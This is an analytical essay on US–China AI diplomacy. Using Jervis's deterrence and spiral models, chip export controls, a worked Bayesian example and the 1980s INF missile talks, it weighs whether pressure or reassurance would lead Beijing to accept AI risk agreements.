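# Negotiating from strength versus reassurance in US–China AI diplomacy

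## What Washington and Beijing disagree about

American officials and analysts disagree about whether negotiating from strength or offering reassurance will persuade China to accept agreements on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Those who favour strength want a wide American lead in AI and use export controls, tariffs, sanctions and other measures to penalise China or deny it technology. Those who favour reassurance want to convince Beijing, through words or acts, that the United States does not intend to exploit or subordinate it. An AI risk agreement is any commitment between the two governments that aims to reduce dangers from AI, from an emergency hotline to an inspected limit on how powerful new systems may become.

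### Anchorage and Acheson

The two governments argued over the word "strength" well before they began to talk about AI. On 18 March 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan met Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Anchorage, Alaska. Two weeks earlier, Blinken had spoken of "the need to engage China from a position of strength" (PBS, *Secretary of State Antony Blinken speaks about U.S. foreign policy*, 2021). The German broadcaster DW reported that the White House used the phrase again just before the talks.

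Neither American used the phrase "from a position of strength" in the room. According to the transcript, Blinken and Sullivan's *Joint Summit Remarks* (2021), Blinken listed American concerns over Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan, cyber attacks and economic coercion, and Sullivan said that the United States did not seek conflict but welcomed "stiff competition". Yang introduced the phrase after his long opening speech and a second round of remarks from the Americans, when he asked whether they meant to speak to China "in a condescending way from a position of strength". He said the United States "does not have the qualification" to do so, and had not had it 20 or 30 years earlier either. Juneau Empire's *US, China wrap up testy 1st face-to-face talks under Biden* quoted a State Department statement after the session that repeated the phrase.

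Wang also complained that Washington had announced new sanctions over Hong Kong the day before his delegation left for Alaska. He told the Americans that this was no way to welcome guests and asked whether they were trying to gain an advantage in the talks. Washington may have timed the sanctions to show strength, but Wang claimed that they only reflected weakness inside the United States.

Both delegations were speaking in front of cameras, so this exchange is better evidence of what a Chinese official cannot accept in public than of what Beijing would concede in private. In the same remarks where he rejected the phrase, Yang also said that cooperation benefits both sides and that China would welcome joint work on space exploration.

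The phrase "negotiating from strength" goes back to the early Cold War. In February 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the United States was creating "situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement" with the Soviet Union (Papers Past, *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression*). Love's *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (1950), a State Department memorandum from that June, condensed his speeches. Acheson's premise was that agreements with Moscow are useless unless they record facts that already exist. His example was Berlin, where the Soviets violated agreements on Western rights until the airlift made this no longer worthwhile. He therefore wanted to build strength before negotiating. He was ready to discuss any outstanding issue, but he thought an American call for talks in early 1950 would raise public hopes in vain and bring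 results only through dangerous concessions. The slogan remained in use after he left office. Coral Bell, who wrote a book about it, said it had "haunted Western diplomacy since 1950" (Kirkus Reviews, *Negotiation from Strength*).

Acheson claimed both that strength brings a rival to agreement and that it keeps the rival to its word afterwards. Both claims recur in the argument over AI. But Acheson mostly meant building up the West's own strength. The instruments in Love's summary are the arms programme, economic aid to Europe and closer alliances, hardly any of which took anything away from the Soviet Union. Blinken similarly said that a position of strength required working with allies. Controls on AI chips, by contrast, preserve the American lead partly by holding China back, so the same measure that strengthens Washington also puts pressure on Beijing.

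### A ladder of agreements

Arguments about whether pressure makes Beijing more or less willing to accept an AI risk agreement rest on two older theories of rivalry: the deterrence model, in which a rival reads concessions as weakness, and the spiral model, in which an insecure rival reads firmness as aggression. Willingness can mean entering negotiations, signing a text, or complying with it, and pressure might make a government more likely to do one of these and less likely to do another.

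The agreements range from those that require almost nothing of the two governments to those that require a great deal. The least demanding is dialogue, in which officials meet and compare views. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, as the Chinese government confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a direct line on which either can warn the other of a serious accident or attack. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the accompanying talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, and Beijing calls them the China–US AI Dialogue.

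The two sides could go a step further by showing each other how they check models before release. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) outlined what this might involve in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Under their proposal, technical experts would trade methods for finding and reducing a short list of dangers: hacking; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's.

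The next level up is limits on use, in which the governments promise to keep AI out of certain decisions or to keep a human involved in them. President Joe Biden and Xi made a statement of this type about nuclear weapons in 2024. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

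At the top are verified limits on development, which would cap what either country may build and include some means of checking. The two countries have no such agreement. Beijing's reluctance is one obstacle, but Washington has also resisted. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, at the time of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

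The two governments have not followed the order of the ladder. The 2024 nuclear statement, a limit on use, came almost two years before the incident channel. It could come early because neither side had to give up much. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. If either side had asked to inspect the other's nuclear command systems, the same promise would have been much higher on the ladder.

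Success in securing a modest agreement is poor evidence that the same approach would secure an ambitious one. If Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing agreed to an incident channel a month later, the pressure might have worked. But an incident channel protects both countries and requires almost no concessions from either, so Beijing might have agreed without the controls, or despite them. Verified limits on AI development would require much more. Checking compliance could mean letting a rival inspect data centres and laboratories, which a government that suspects the rival's motives has good reason to refuse. A cap on development also tends to lock in the ranking at the time of signing, which favours the country in front. A wide American lead could therefore make Beijing more eager to talk but less willing to accept a cap.

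The failure of modest efforts at cooperation can also be a poor guide to the prospects of a treaty. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the talks drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute much of this to the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

### Chips and computing power

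American control over computing hardware is the most important source of pressure in this dispute. US export controls require companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department before selling certain advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing access to Chinese users. The department can refuse the licence or attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that one purpose of the controls is to frustrate China's policy of using commercial advances in chips and AI for military ends.

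Developers need such chips both to train models and to run them. In training, they run enormous quantities of text and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers after each batch, which takes more arithmetic than ordinary processors can do in a useful time. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, called computing power "the most important ingredient" for the most advanced systems. Running a finished model also takes computing power, and using more of it improves the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyber attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None completed it unless the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

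Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, a country that bought the same amount of computing power every quarter would see its share of new capacity fall by about 60 per cent in a year. Export controls can therefore have an effect without stopping Chinese purchases altogether, as long as they keep those purchases from growing.

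In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed the first broad export controls on the chips that train and run AI models and on the equipment that makes those chips. Washington then brought in the Netherlands and Japan, home to important makers of that equipment, and extended the rules to remote computing. In 2026 it also restricted foreign access to some AI models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces this sequence. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that the controls had made limited progress in holding back Chinese AI and had clearly sped up Beijing's drive to make its own chips.

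The controls have also had large gaps. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand. The Commerce Department did not act against this until 16 November 2026, by which time billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Under the new rule, firms in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington sees a raised risk of diversion to China, need licences for advanced chips, but systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt. Anyone who credits chip controls with bringing Beijing into talks in May or September 2026 has to account for how much computing power China could still reach at the time.

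Pressure is conditional if it ends when the other side makes a stated concession, and unconditional if it stays regardless. Under conditional pressure, Beijing weighs the concession against the relief. It has to believe both that the pressure will continue if it refuses and that Washington will lift it if it agrees. The second belief requires some reassurance, even in a policy of strength. Unconditional pressure can help to produce an agreement only by changing the balance between the two countries, so that China sees more to gain from talking or less to gain from holding out.

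The November rule is unconditional in form. The Commerce Department presented it as a way to stop users getting around existing restrictions, not as an offer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The trade publication PYMNTS reported that the licences came with volume caps, testing requirements and a 25 per cent tariff. None of these conditions on the sale requires the Chinese government to do anything about AI risk, so the H200 decision does not test a bargain in which Washington eases controls in return for safety commitments from Beijing.

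### From the chip controls to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. By the third meeting they were on warm terms in spite of fresh friction over chips, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported. The main events up to then were these:

- October 2022: the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools that make them.
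- May 2024: American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 2025: Trump escalated tariffs, and China answered with export controls on rare earths, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) recalls.
- December 2025 to January 2026: the Trump administration opened the way for limited H200 sales to China.
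- May 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to an official dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models, and later lifted part of the order.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi met in Washington, agreed to the AI incident channel and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.
- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.
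- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Who stands where in 2026

The news site Domino Theory outlined the American debate in the week after the Beijing summit. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants to combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls and the widest possible American lead. Anthropic also favours tighter controls, and Bessent credits the American lead for the quality of the talks without saying what part the controls play in that lead. On the other side, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expects tighter restrictions to make technical dialogue harder, and the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider looser controls in exchange for a safety pact. Views on whether to keep the talks separate from the chip dispute don't follow the same split. MacCarthy and Schonander want them kept separate, and so does McGuire, who would tighten export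 controls but leave them off the agenda. It is doubtful that Beijing will accept that separation. In May 2026, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted reports that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks, and expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls. By July, according to Asia Times, Chinese commentators were predicting even tighter American curbs and arguing that these would only push Chinese firms further towards self-sufficiency.

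## Two models of how a rival responds to pressure

Some American officials expect pressure to push Beijing into an agreement, while some Chinese commentators expect it to backfire. They disagree about what the Chinese government wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined a similar disagreement about the Soviet Union in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he contrasted deterrence with what he called the spiral model. The label "deterrence model" comes from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*.

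### What each model assumes about the rival

In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it admits and will try to take it whenever the risk looks low. The danger is that it underestimates how hard the other side will fight, and concessions make this mistake more likely. A government that wins a concession after making threats concludes that the threats worked, so it makes more of them. If the conciliatory side later sets a limit, the rival assumes it is bluffing and crosses the limit, so firmness from the start would have been safer.

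In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to keep what it has and fears losing it. Threats and penalties confirm that fear, so the rival widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The side that imposed the penalty thinks it was only defending itself, so it takes this reaction as proof of hostility and decides the penalty was too mild. Two countries with fairly small differences can escalate to war this way.

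Firmness therefore restrains an expansionist state that conciliation would tempt, but it provokes a frightened state that conciliation would calm. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, linked the deterrence model to the Second World War and the spiral model to the First, though he thought neither war fitted its model very well. He also argued that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about a particular state's intentions and much less about how states behave in general, so someone can consistently think that threats were right for one rival and wrong for another.

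The MIT handout lists further conditions that affect the choice, some of which matter for chips. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, because a strong state is more likely to conclude that its own threats produced them. They are also riskier when they add to the rival's power, because the rival can then pursue goals that were previously out of reach. Advanced chips add to power in this way, and a Chinese company that obtains them can keep training models with them whatever happens to the agreement. But a state that considers its demand legitimate is less likely to read a concession as weakness. If Chinese officials see the controls as unjust, they may see easing them as a correction. According to the handout, some rivals may respond badly to both threats and concessions, so the failure of pressure is not in itself an argument for reassurance.

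Governments find it hard to recognise a spiral when they are in one. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, a senator asked Dean Acheson whether a country that was not planning aggression had any cause to fear the new alliance. Acheson said it did not, and added that a country which felt threatened should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis (1978) quotes the exchange in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to show the problem with assuming that the innocent have nothing to fear, which turns any objection into evidence of guilt.

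Acheson made the same assumption about China a year later. As American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, he said that China understood the United States was no threat to it and so would not intervene. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that it had no reason to feel threatened, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, gave the standard argument for erring on the side of strength. If the Soviets were aggressive, America would need the extra arms, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. One could defend chip controls the same way, since if China turned out not to be aggressive, America would only have lost some chip sales. On the spiral model, this argument leaves out the main risk, that the extra arms can turn a frightened rival into a dangerous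 one.

Governments can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s, British governments believed that better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, which made them too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Hostility can also rise step by step without the steps causing it. In 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after Washington imposed an oil embargo on it, an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants to cut a rival off from a vital import. But Jervis argues that the spiral model does not explain the attack. Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to letting Japan succeed, so the escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed.

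### The security dilemma, and how AI fits it

Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This problem, called the security dilemma, can start a spiral even when no one behaves foolishly. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also seize German colonies and trade. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, since it explains how states that want only security can still end up competing.

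In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of. He distinguishes three types, each with its own causes and solutions. In one, which comes from the security dilemma, a state knowingly protects itself by means that threaten others. The type of spiral affects what reassurance can do. Better explanations might help if American officials did not realise how chip controls look from Beijing, but there is no misunderstanding to clear up if they know and think the controls necessary anyway.

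In his 1978 article, Jervis asks what makes cooperation more likely despite the security dilemma, and gives most weight to how much a state would lose if the other side cheated. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does, but a more vulnerable one has to assume the worst. Americans divided along these lines over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

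By the same reasoning, a wide American lead in AI should make American governments more willing to sign an agreement, because it reduces the harm to the United States if China cheats. But Jervis points out that a state made safe by being much stronger than its neighbours can also exploit them. The neighbours then grow apprehensive, acquire more arms and become less likely to cooperate. A wide American lead could therefore make China less willing to sign.

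Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence, which covers both whether a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on protection and whether there is an advantage in striking first. The second is whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. States that only want security can have it without alarming each other when defence has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation are easy to tell apart. If offence has the advantage and all preparations look alike, even a peaceful state has to arm like an aggressor. Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to this situation.

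Offensive and defensive work in AI are very hard to tell apart. Developers can use the same chips, and often the same model, to design drugs, find flaws in their own country's software or break into another's. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would learn how much computing it can do, but not what the computing is for. Jervis's clearest examples of defensive arms, such as forts, cannot move, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and run wherever there are suitable chips.

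Some safety work is defensive, like a fort. Training a model to refuse help with biological weapons threatens nobody, and neither does protecting the model from theft, so both are good subjects for an early agreement. But an aggressor would also benefit from a laboratory that nobody can break into, just as, in Jervis's example, criminals can use bulletproof vests as well as policemen can.

It is less clear whether AI favours offence. An attacker on a computer network needs to find only one flaw while the defender has to fix them all, but a defender with a better model can fix many of them before an attack. The advantage of moving first depends mostly on whether the leading country can use its models to build better ones faster than others can follow. If it can, waiting for proof of a rival's intentions is dangerous, but waiting carries little risk if others catch up within months.

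Beliefs about whether offence has the advantage may matter more than the facts. European leaders in 1914 thought it had a great advantage and acted on that belief, but trench warfare showed that they were wrong. If Washington and Beijing both believe that the first country to build far more capable AI systems will dominate the other, they will behave as though offence has the advantage, whether or not it does.

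Offensive and defensive uses of AI are therefore hard to tell apart, and it is unclear which has the advantage. Measures that one side takes for safety may plausibly alarm the other, as the spiral model predicts. But reassurance is also risky. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. AI fails at least the first of these conditions.

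A weaker country will sometimes accept a cap that leaves it behind. In 1922 Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could defeat the American fleet only near its own coast, but without fortified bases the Americans would have had trouble attacking Japan, so Japan gained safety in exchange for giving up equality. A similar bargain over AI would need something other than distance to keep the leading country from using its lead to threaten the other.

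### A worked example

A short calculation shows how a chip control can lead a rival to refuse an AI risk agreement it would otherwise accept. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of Chinese opinion.

Washington proposes an agreement, and Beijing believes with probability q that the proposal is sincere. If it is, China gains b by accepting. If it is a manoeuvre to hold China back, China loses h by accepting. Refusal costs c, the penalty that acceptance would lift. Beijing accepts if

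q·b − (1−q)·h ≥ −c

The left side is the average value of accepting and the right side is the value of refusing. Suppose q = 0.5, b = 4 and h = 3, and no penalty depends on the answer, so c = 0. Accepting is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. Refusing is worth 0, so Beijing accepts.

Washington then announces a new chip control. Beijing thinks there was a 40 per cent chance that a sincere American government would do this and a 90 per cent chance that one seeking dominance would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

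q = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 4/13 ≈ 0.31

Accepting is now worth (4/13) × 4 − (9/13) × 3 ≈ −0.85, so Beijing refuses the offer even though its terms have not changed.

Washington has three ways back:

- It can attach a penalty to refusal, and promise to lift it on acceptance, so that c is at least 0.85.
- It can make the agreement more valuable to China, raising b from 4 to at least 6.75.
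- It can restore trust until q is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

Trading chips for safety belongs with the penalties, because it makes relief from existing controls depend on Beijing's answer. Reassurance changes q, usually through a costly signal, an act that a government with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating. Washington could also reduce h, the harm to China if the offer turns out to be a trick. If h were 1.77 instead of 3, Beijing would accept despite its doubts. Jervis recommends making the other side less vulnerable in this way, and suggests breaking a large bargain into small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

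An unconditional chip control leaves c at zero. China suffers from the control whether it accepts or refuses, so the control gives it no reason to accept, and the damage to q remains. Jervis came to a similar conclusion without numbers. He wrote that if a state cannot make deadlock the worst outcome for its rival, coercion will probably fail in the short run because the rival can refuse. In the long run, coercion is dangerous because the rival is likely to decide that the state is aggressive.

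If Beijing thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that Washington will lift a conditional control as promised, the harm from the control has to be about twice as large, at 1.7. Sanctions researchers call this the commitment problem.

A supporter of the deterrence model could fairly object to the 40 and 90 per cent figures. With these payoffs, Beijing still accepts if a sincere American government is at least three-quarters as likely to impose the control as one seeking dominance, for instance 70 per cent against 90. If Chinese officials assume that every American government will restrict chips, they learn nothing from a new restriction and q stays at 0.5.

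The inequality also has no term for the hope of a better offer. If Beijing expects to gain 1 by holding out, it will turn down the original proposal, which is worth only 0.5. A chip control that ended this hope without doing much damage to q would lead Beijing to accept, even though c is still zero. This is how firmness should work under the deterrence model. A control might also raise b, if China fell behind and saw more to gain from slowing the race. So unconditional pressure can succeed, but only if these effects outweigh the damage to trust.

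### The missile talks of 1981 to 1987

Supporters of both models can cite the US–Soviet negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that could threaten Europe but not cross the Atlantic, as evidence. The Soviet Union began deploying a new one, the SS-20, in 1976. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American missiles in response, including the Pershing II, while also negotiating. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing intermediate-range missiles.

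Moscow refused, and American Pershings arrived in West Germany in November 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out in response, according to Causes' *Reagan & Gorbachev Signed the INF Treaty to Ban Certain Nukes*. That same month, NATO rehearsed using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet military put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared a real attack. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but in January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech, in which he asked for dialogue and argued that America's recovered strength had made this a good time for it.

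The two sides resumed talks on 12 March 1985, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987), a staff paper from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader the day before, but his predecessors had agreed in January to resume talks, with the Pershings still in place.

Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation on these missiles, described what followed in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty Part II* (2016). The two main obstacles were the SS-20s aimed at Asia and the older Pershing I missiles in West Germany, which Moscow feared the Americans could upgrade. Moscow also kept changing its position on whether a treaty had to wait for a settlement on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. In 1985 Gorbachev indicated that he would sign a separate treaty on the European missiles. He made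 the treaty conditional on SDI again in January 1986, dropped the condition in February, and restored it at the Reykjavik summit that October. He finally dropped it on 28 February 1987.

In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a freeze on shorter-range missiles. When Shultz insisted on equal numbers, Gorbachev offered zero in Europe and 100 each elsewhere. Shultz turned that down too, and Gorbachev offered zero worldwide. In July he gave up the 100 longer-range missiles he had wanted to keep in Asia. By then, according to the State Department history *Milestones*, NATO's foreign ministers had removed the last major obstacle to the Soviet proposal. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December.

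On the deterrence reading, firmness produced all this. ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016) credits NATO's unity and Gorbachev's realisation that it was better to go to zero than to live with the Pershings. The Soviets walked out of the talks over the deployment, failed to stop it and came back. The final terms included the zero option Reagan had proposed six years earlier, and in Shultz's meeting with Gorbachev each refusal brought a better offer.

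On the spiral reading, the deployment led to a walkout, a war scare and more than a year without negotiations, and the treaty became possible only once each leader found the other less threatening. Brookings (2016) emphasises that Gorbachev questioned spending so much on arms when the Soviet economy was in such trouble, that Reagan took more interest in serious reductions in his second term, and that the treaty met both sides' security interests. *Gorbachev accepts ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles* (HISTORY.com) notes that Reagan was deeply suspicious of Gorbachev at first and began to think progress possible after they met in November 1985.

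Glitman's account of the missiles in Asia fits neither reading well, because the Soviets made an important concession without a matching American threat or much American reassurance. The Americans had no comparable missiles there to trade. Glitman looked for leverage, including a possible deployment in Alaska, but found no support for it. Gorbachev gave up his Asian missiles anyway and announced it in an Indonesian newspaper. Glitman thought Gorbachev could not ask Asian countries for closer relations while keeping missiles pointed at them. Glitman had pressed this contradiction on his Soviet counterparts, but the motive came from Soviet policy in Asia.

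The talks also involved both conditional and unconditional pressure. The Pershings were conditional from the start, because Reagan had offered before the first one arrived to cancel them if Moscow gave up its own missiles. SDI was closer to unconditional, since Reagan refused at Reykjavik even to confine it to the laboratory. The Pershings were eventually traded away, while the dispute over SDI repeatedly delayed agreement, although Moscow finally signed with SDI still in place. Most American chip controls are also closer to unconditional, so the success of the Pershings is weak evidence for them.

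A limit of zero was also easier to verify, an advantage that an AI agreement would lack. If Moscow had kept 100 missiles, Glitman explained, inspectors would have had to check that the next one they saw was not the 101st. With a limit of zero, any missile was a violation. Neither the United States nor China is going to give up AI altogether, so a limit on its development would have to be set above zero and would require more inspection.

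Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, re-examined the wider conflict after the Soviet archives had begun to open. He found that both sides had believed in strength. Stalin told his foreign minister that Moscow would get nothing serious from Britain and America if it gave in to intimidation. Jervis also found that parts of the Cold War fit the spiral model. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and organised for attack. This led Washington to expand its nuclear options, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union.

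But he did not think a spiral explained the whole Cold War. He saw it as fundamentally a clash of social systems, and he doubted that even the best diplomacy could have ended it before Soviet aims changed under Gorbachev. If he is right, the missile treaty is poor evidence of what either pressure or reassurance would achieve with a government whose aims stay the same.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

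Jervis warned in the same article that behaviour alone seldom shows which model applies, because a state can take the same hostile step out of greed or fear. Historians of the Cold War can search the archives for signs that leaders were afraid, regretted the conflict and would have settled for the status quo. Outsiders can't do this for the Chinese leadership's decisions in 2026, so they have to rely on patterns in what Beijing does. The two models predict different behaviour on some points.

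| Observation | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of concessions | They follow new pressure | They follow reassurance or a truce, and new pressure brings delay or counter-coercion |
| Content of concessions | Beijing accepts costly terms that it had refused before | Under pressure Beijing accepts only what it already wanted, and costly terms require protection against exploitation |
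| Durability | Beijing complies while it fears the consequences of cheating | Beijing complies while it trusts American intentions, and withdraws after new pressure |
| When pressure eases | Beijing asks for more or complies less | Beijing relaxes its own measures and cooperates more |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe, but also the easiest to misread. Soviet negotiators returned more than a year after the Pershings arrived, and took another two years to make the decisive concessions. Many other things can change a government's policy over that long a period. Even when Beijing makes a concession within days of a new control, it may have prepared the concession beforehand. Timing is more convincing evidence when the same sequence recurs, or when officials in the country under pressure give the same reasons for their decision in private as in public.

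The content of Beijing's response is more informative. Agreement to an incident channel fits both models, because Beijing gives up little by agreeing. If Beijing opened its data centres to inspectors soon after Washington tightened chip controls, without any guarantee in return, that would be hard to explain with the spiral model. A refusal would be weaker evidence, since an expansionist government and a frightened one would both have reasons to keep inspectors out.

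To judge whether an agreement is durable, observers need to know what each side promised and whether it kept its promises. A commitment that neither side can check will look durable whatever Beijing does. The most useful time to watch is just after a new dispute. Under the spiral model, a new American export control should endanger existing agreements, even those unrelated to chips, whereas under the deterrence model it should make Beijing more careful to keep them.

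Easing pressure may be the best test of the two models, because they predict opposite reactions. After Washington agreed to remove the Pershings, Moscow did not respond with larger demands. In December 1988, a year after the treaty and while the missiles were still being withdrawn, Gorbachev announced deep cuts in Soviet conventional forces. This counts against the idea that any concession invites more demands, though it may only show that Soviet aims had already changed.

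Governments also tend to ease pressure when relations are already improving, so the improvement may cause the easing. The clearest evidence would come from a case in which Washington lifted a measure for reasons unrelated to China's conduct, such as a court ruling or lobbying by American companies, and Beijing then either relaxed its own measures or asked for more.

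## The proposal to widen the American lead first

Chris McGuire wants Washington to apply pressure now and negotiate limits on AI later. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department during Trump's first term and led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he advised Trump in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* not to seek a safety agreement there. He recommended a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls to create the conditions for a later agreement, alongside talks on AI safety that excluded those controls.

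### McGuire's reasoning

McGuire thinks Beijing fears falling further behind the United States far more than it fears terrorists misusing AI. He estimated that China was eight months behind, close enough to believe it could catch up, and that in 2026 it would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. He argues that as long as Beijing hopes to catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, it will refuse any limit that matters, or sign one and break it.

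He also expects Beijing to treat limits on AI as a form of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet decline. He also thinks Chinese leaders lack the experience Washington and Moscow gained from the Cuban missile crisis. Those two governments signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within a year of the crisis. He is only partly right about China's inexperience, because China fought Soviet troops on its border in 1969, and many of its leaders left Beijing that October for fear of a Soviet attack.

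McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

- Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises.
- It could tighten the controls to widen the American lead.
- It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

He chooses the second because the first means gambling on Chinese goodwill and the third means gambling on a catastrophe. He doesn't consider easing the controls in stages, each conditional on Chinese compliance.

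His plan has five steps. Most of them bear on some part of the acceptance inequality, q·b − (1−q)·h ≥ −c:

1. Washington stops China from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, and from making its own with American tools. These controls are unconditional, so c, the cost of refusing, stays at zero.
2. The American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing stops hoping to catch up, so it gains less by holding out. The inequality leaves this out.
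3. Beijing comes to see American AI as a grave threat. An agreement that also limits the United States is now worth more to China, so b rises.
4. Beijing accepts limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on America's.
5. Beijing complies, because it fears that Washington would use its better models to detect cheating and punish it. This concerns a decision after signing, which the inequality does not cover.

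Nothing in the plan raises Beijing's belief that the American offer is sincere (q), and the first step probably lowers it. With the invented numbers used earlier, fear would have to raise the agreement's value to China (b) by about 70 per cent, from 4 to 6.75, to make up for the lost trust. If a wider lead also gave Washington more ways to exploit a deal, raising h from 3 to 4, b would have to reach 9.

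### Anthropic and Beall on leverage

In the week of the summit, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a similar case through two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

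Anthropic expects a long lead to help safety in two ways. First, it would give American developers more time. When a rival is close behind, companies are tempted to skip tests and governments are reluctant to regulate them. Second, it would give Washington leverage to secure Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. The first benefit doesn't require China's agreement, so it could survive even if McGuire's plan failed. But the time is only useful if American companies spend some of it on safety, which would shorten the lead.

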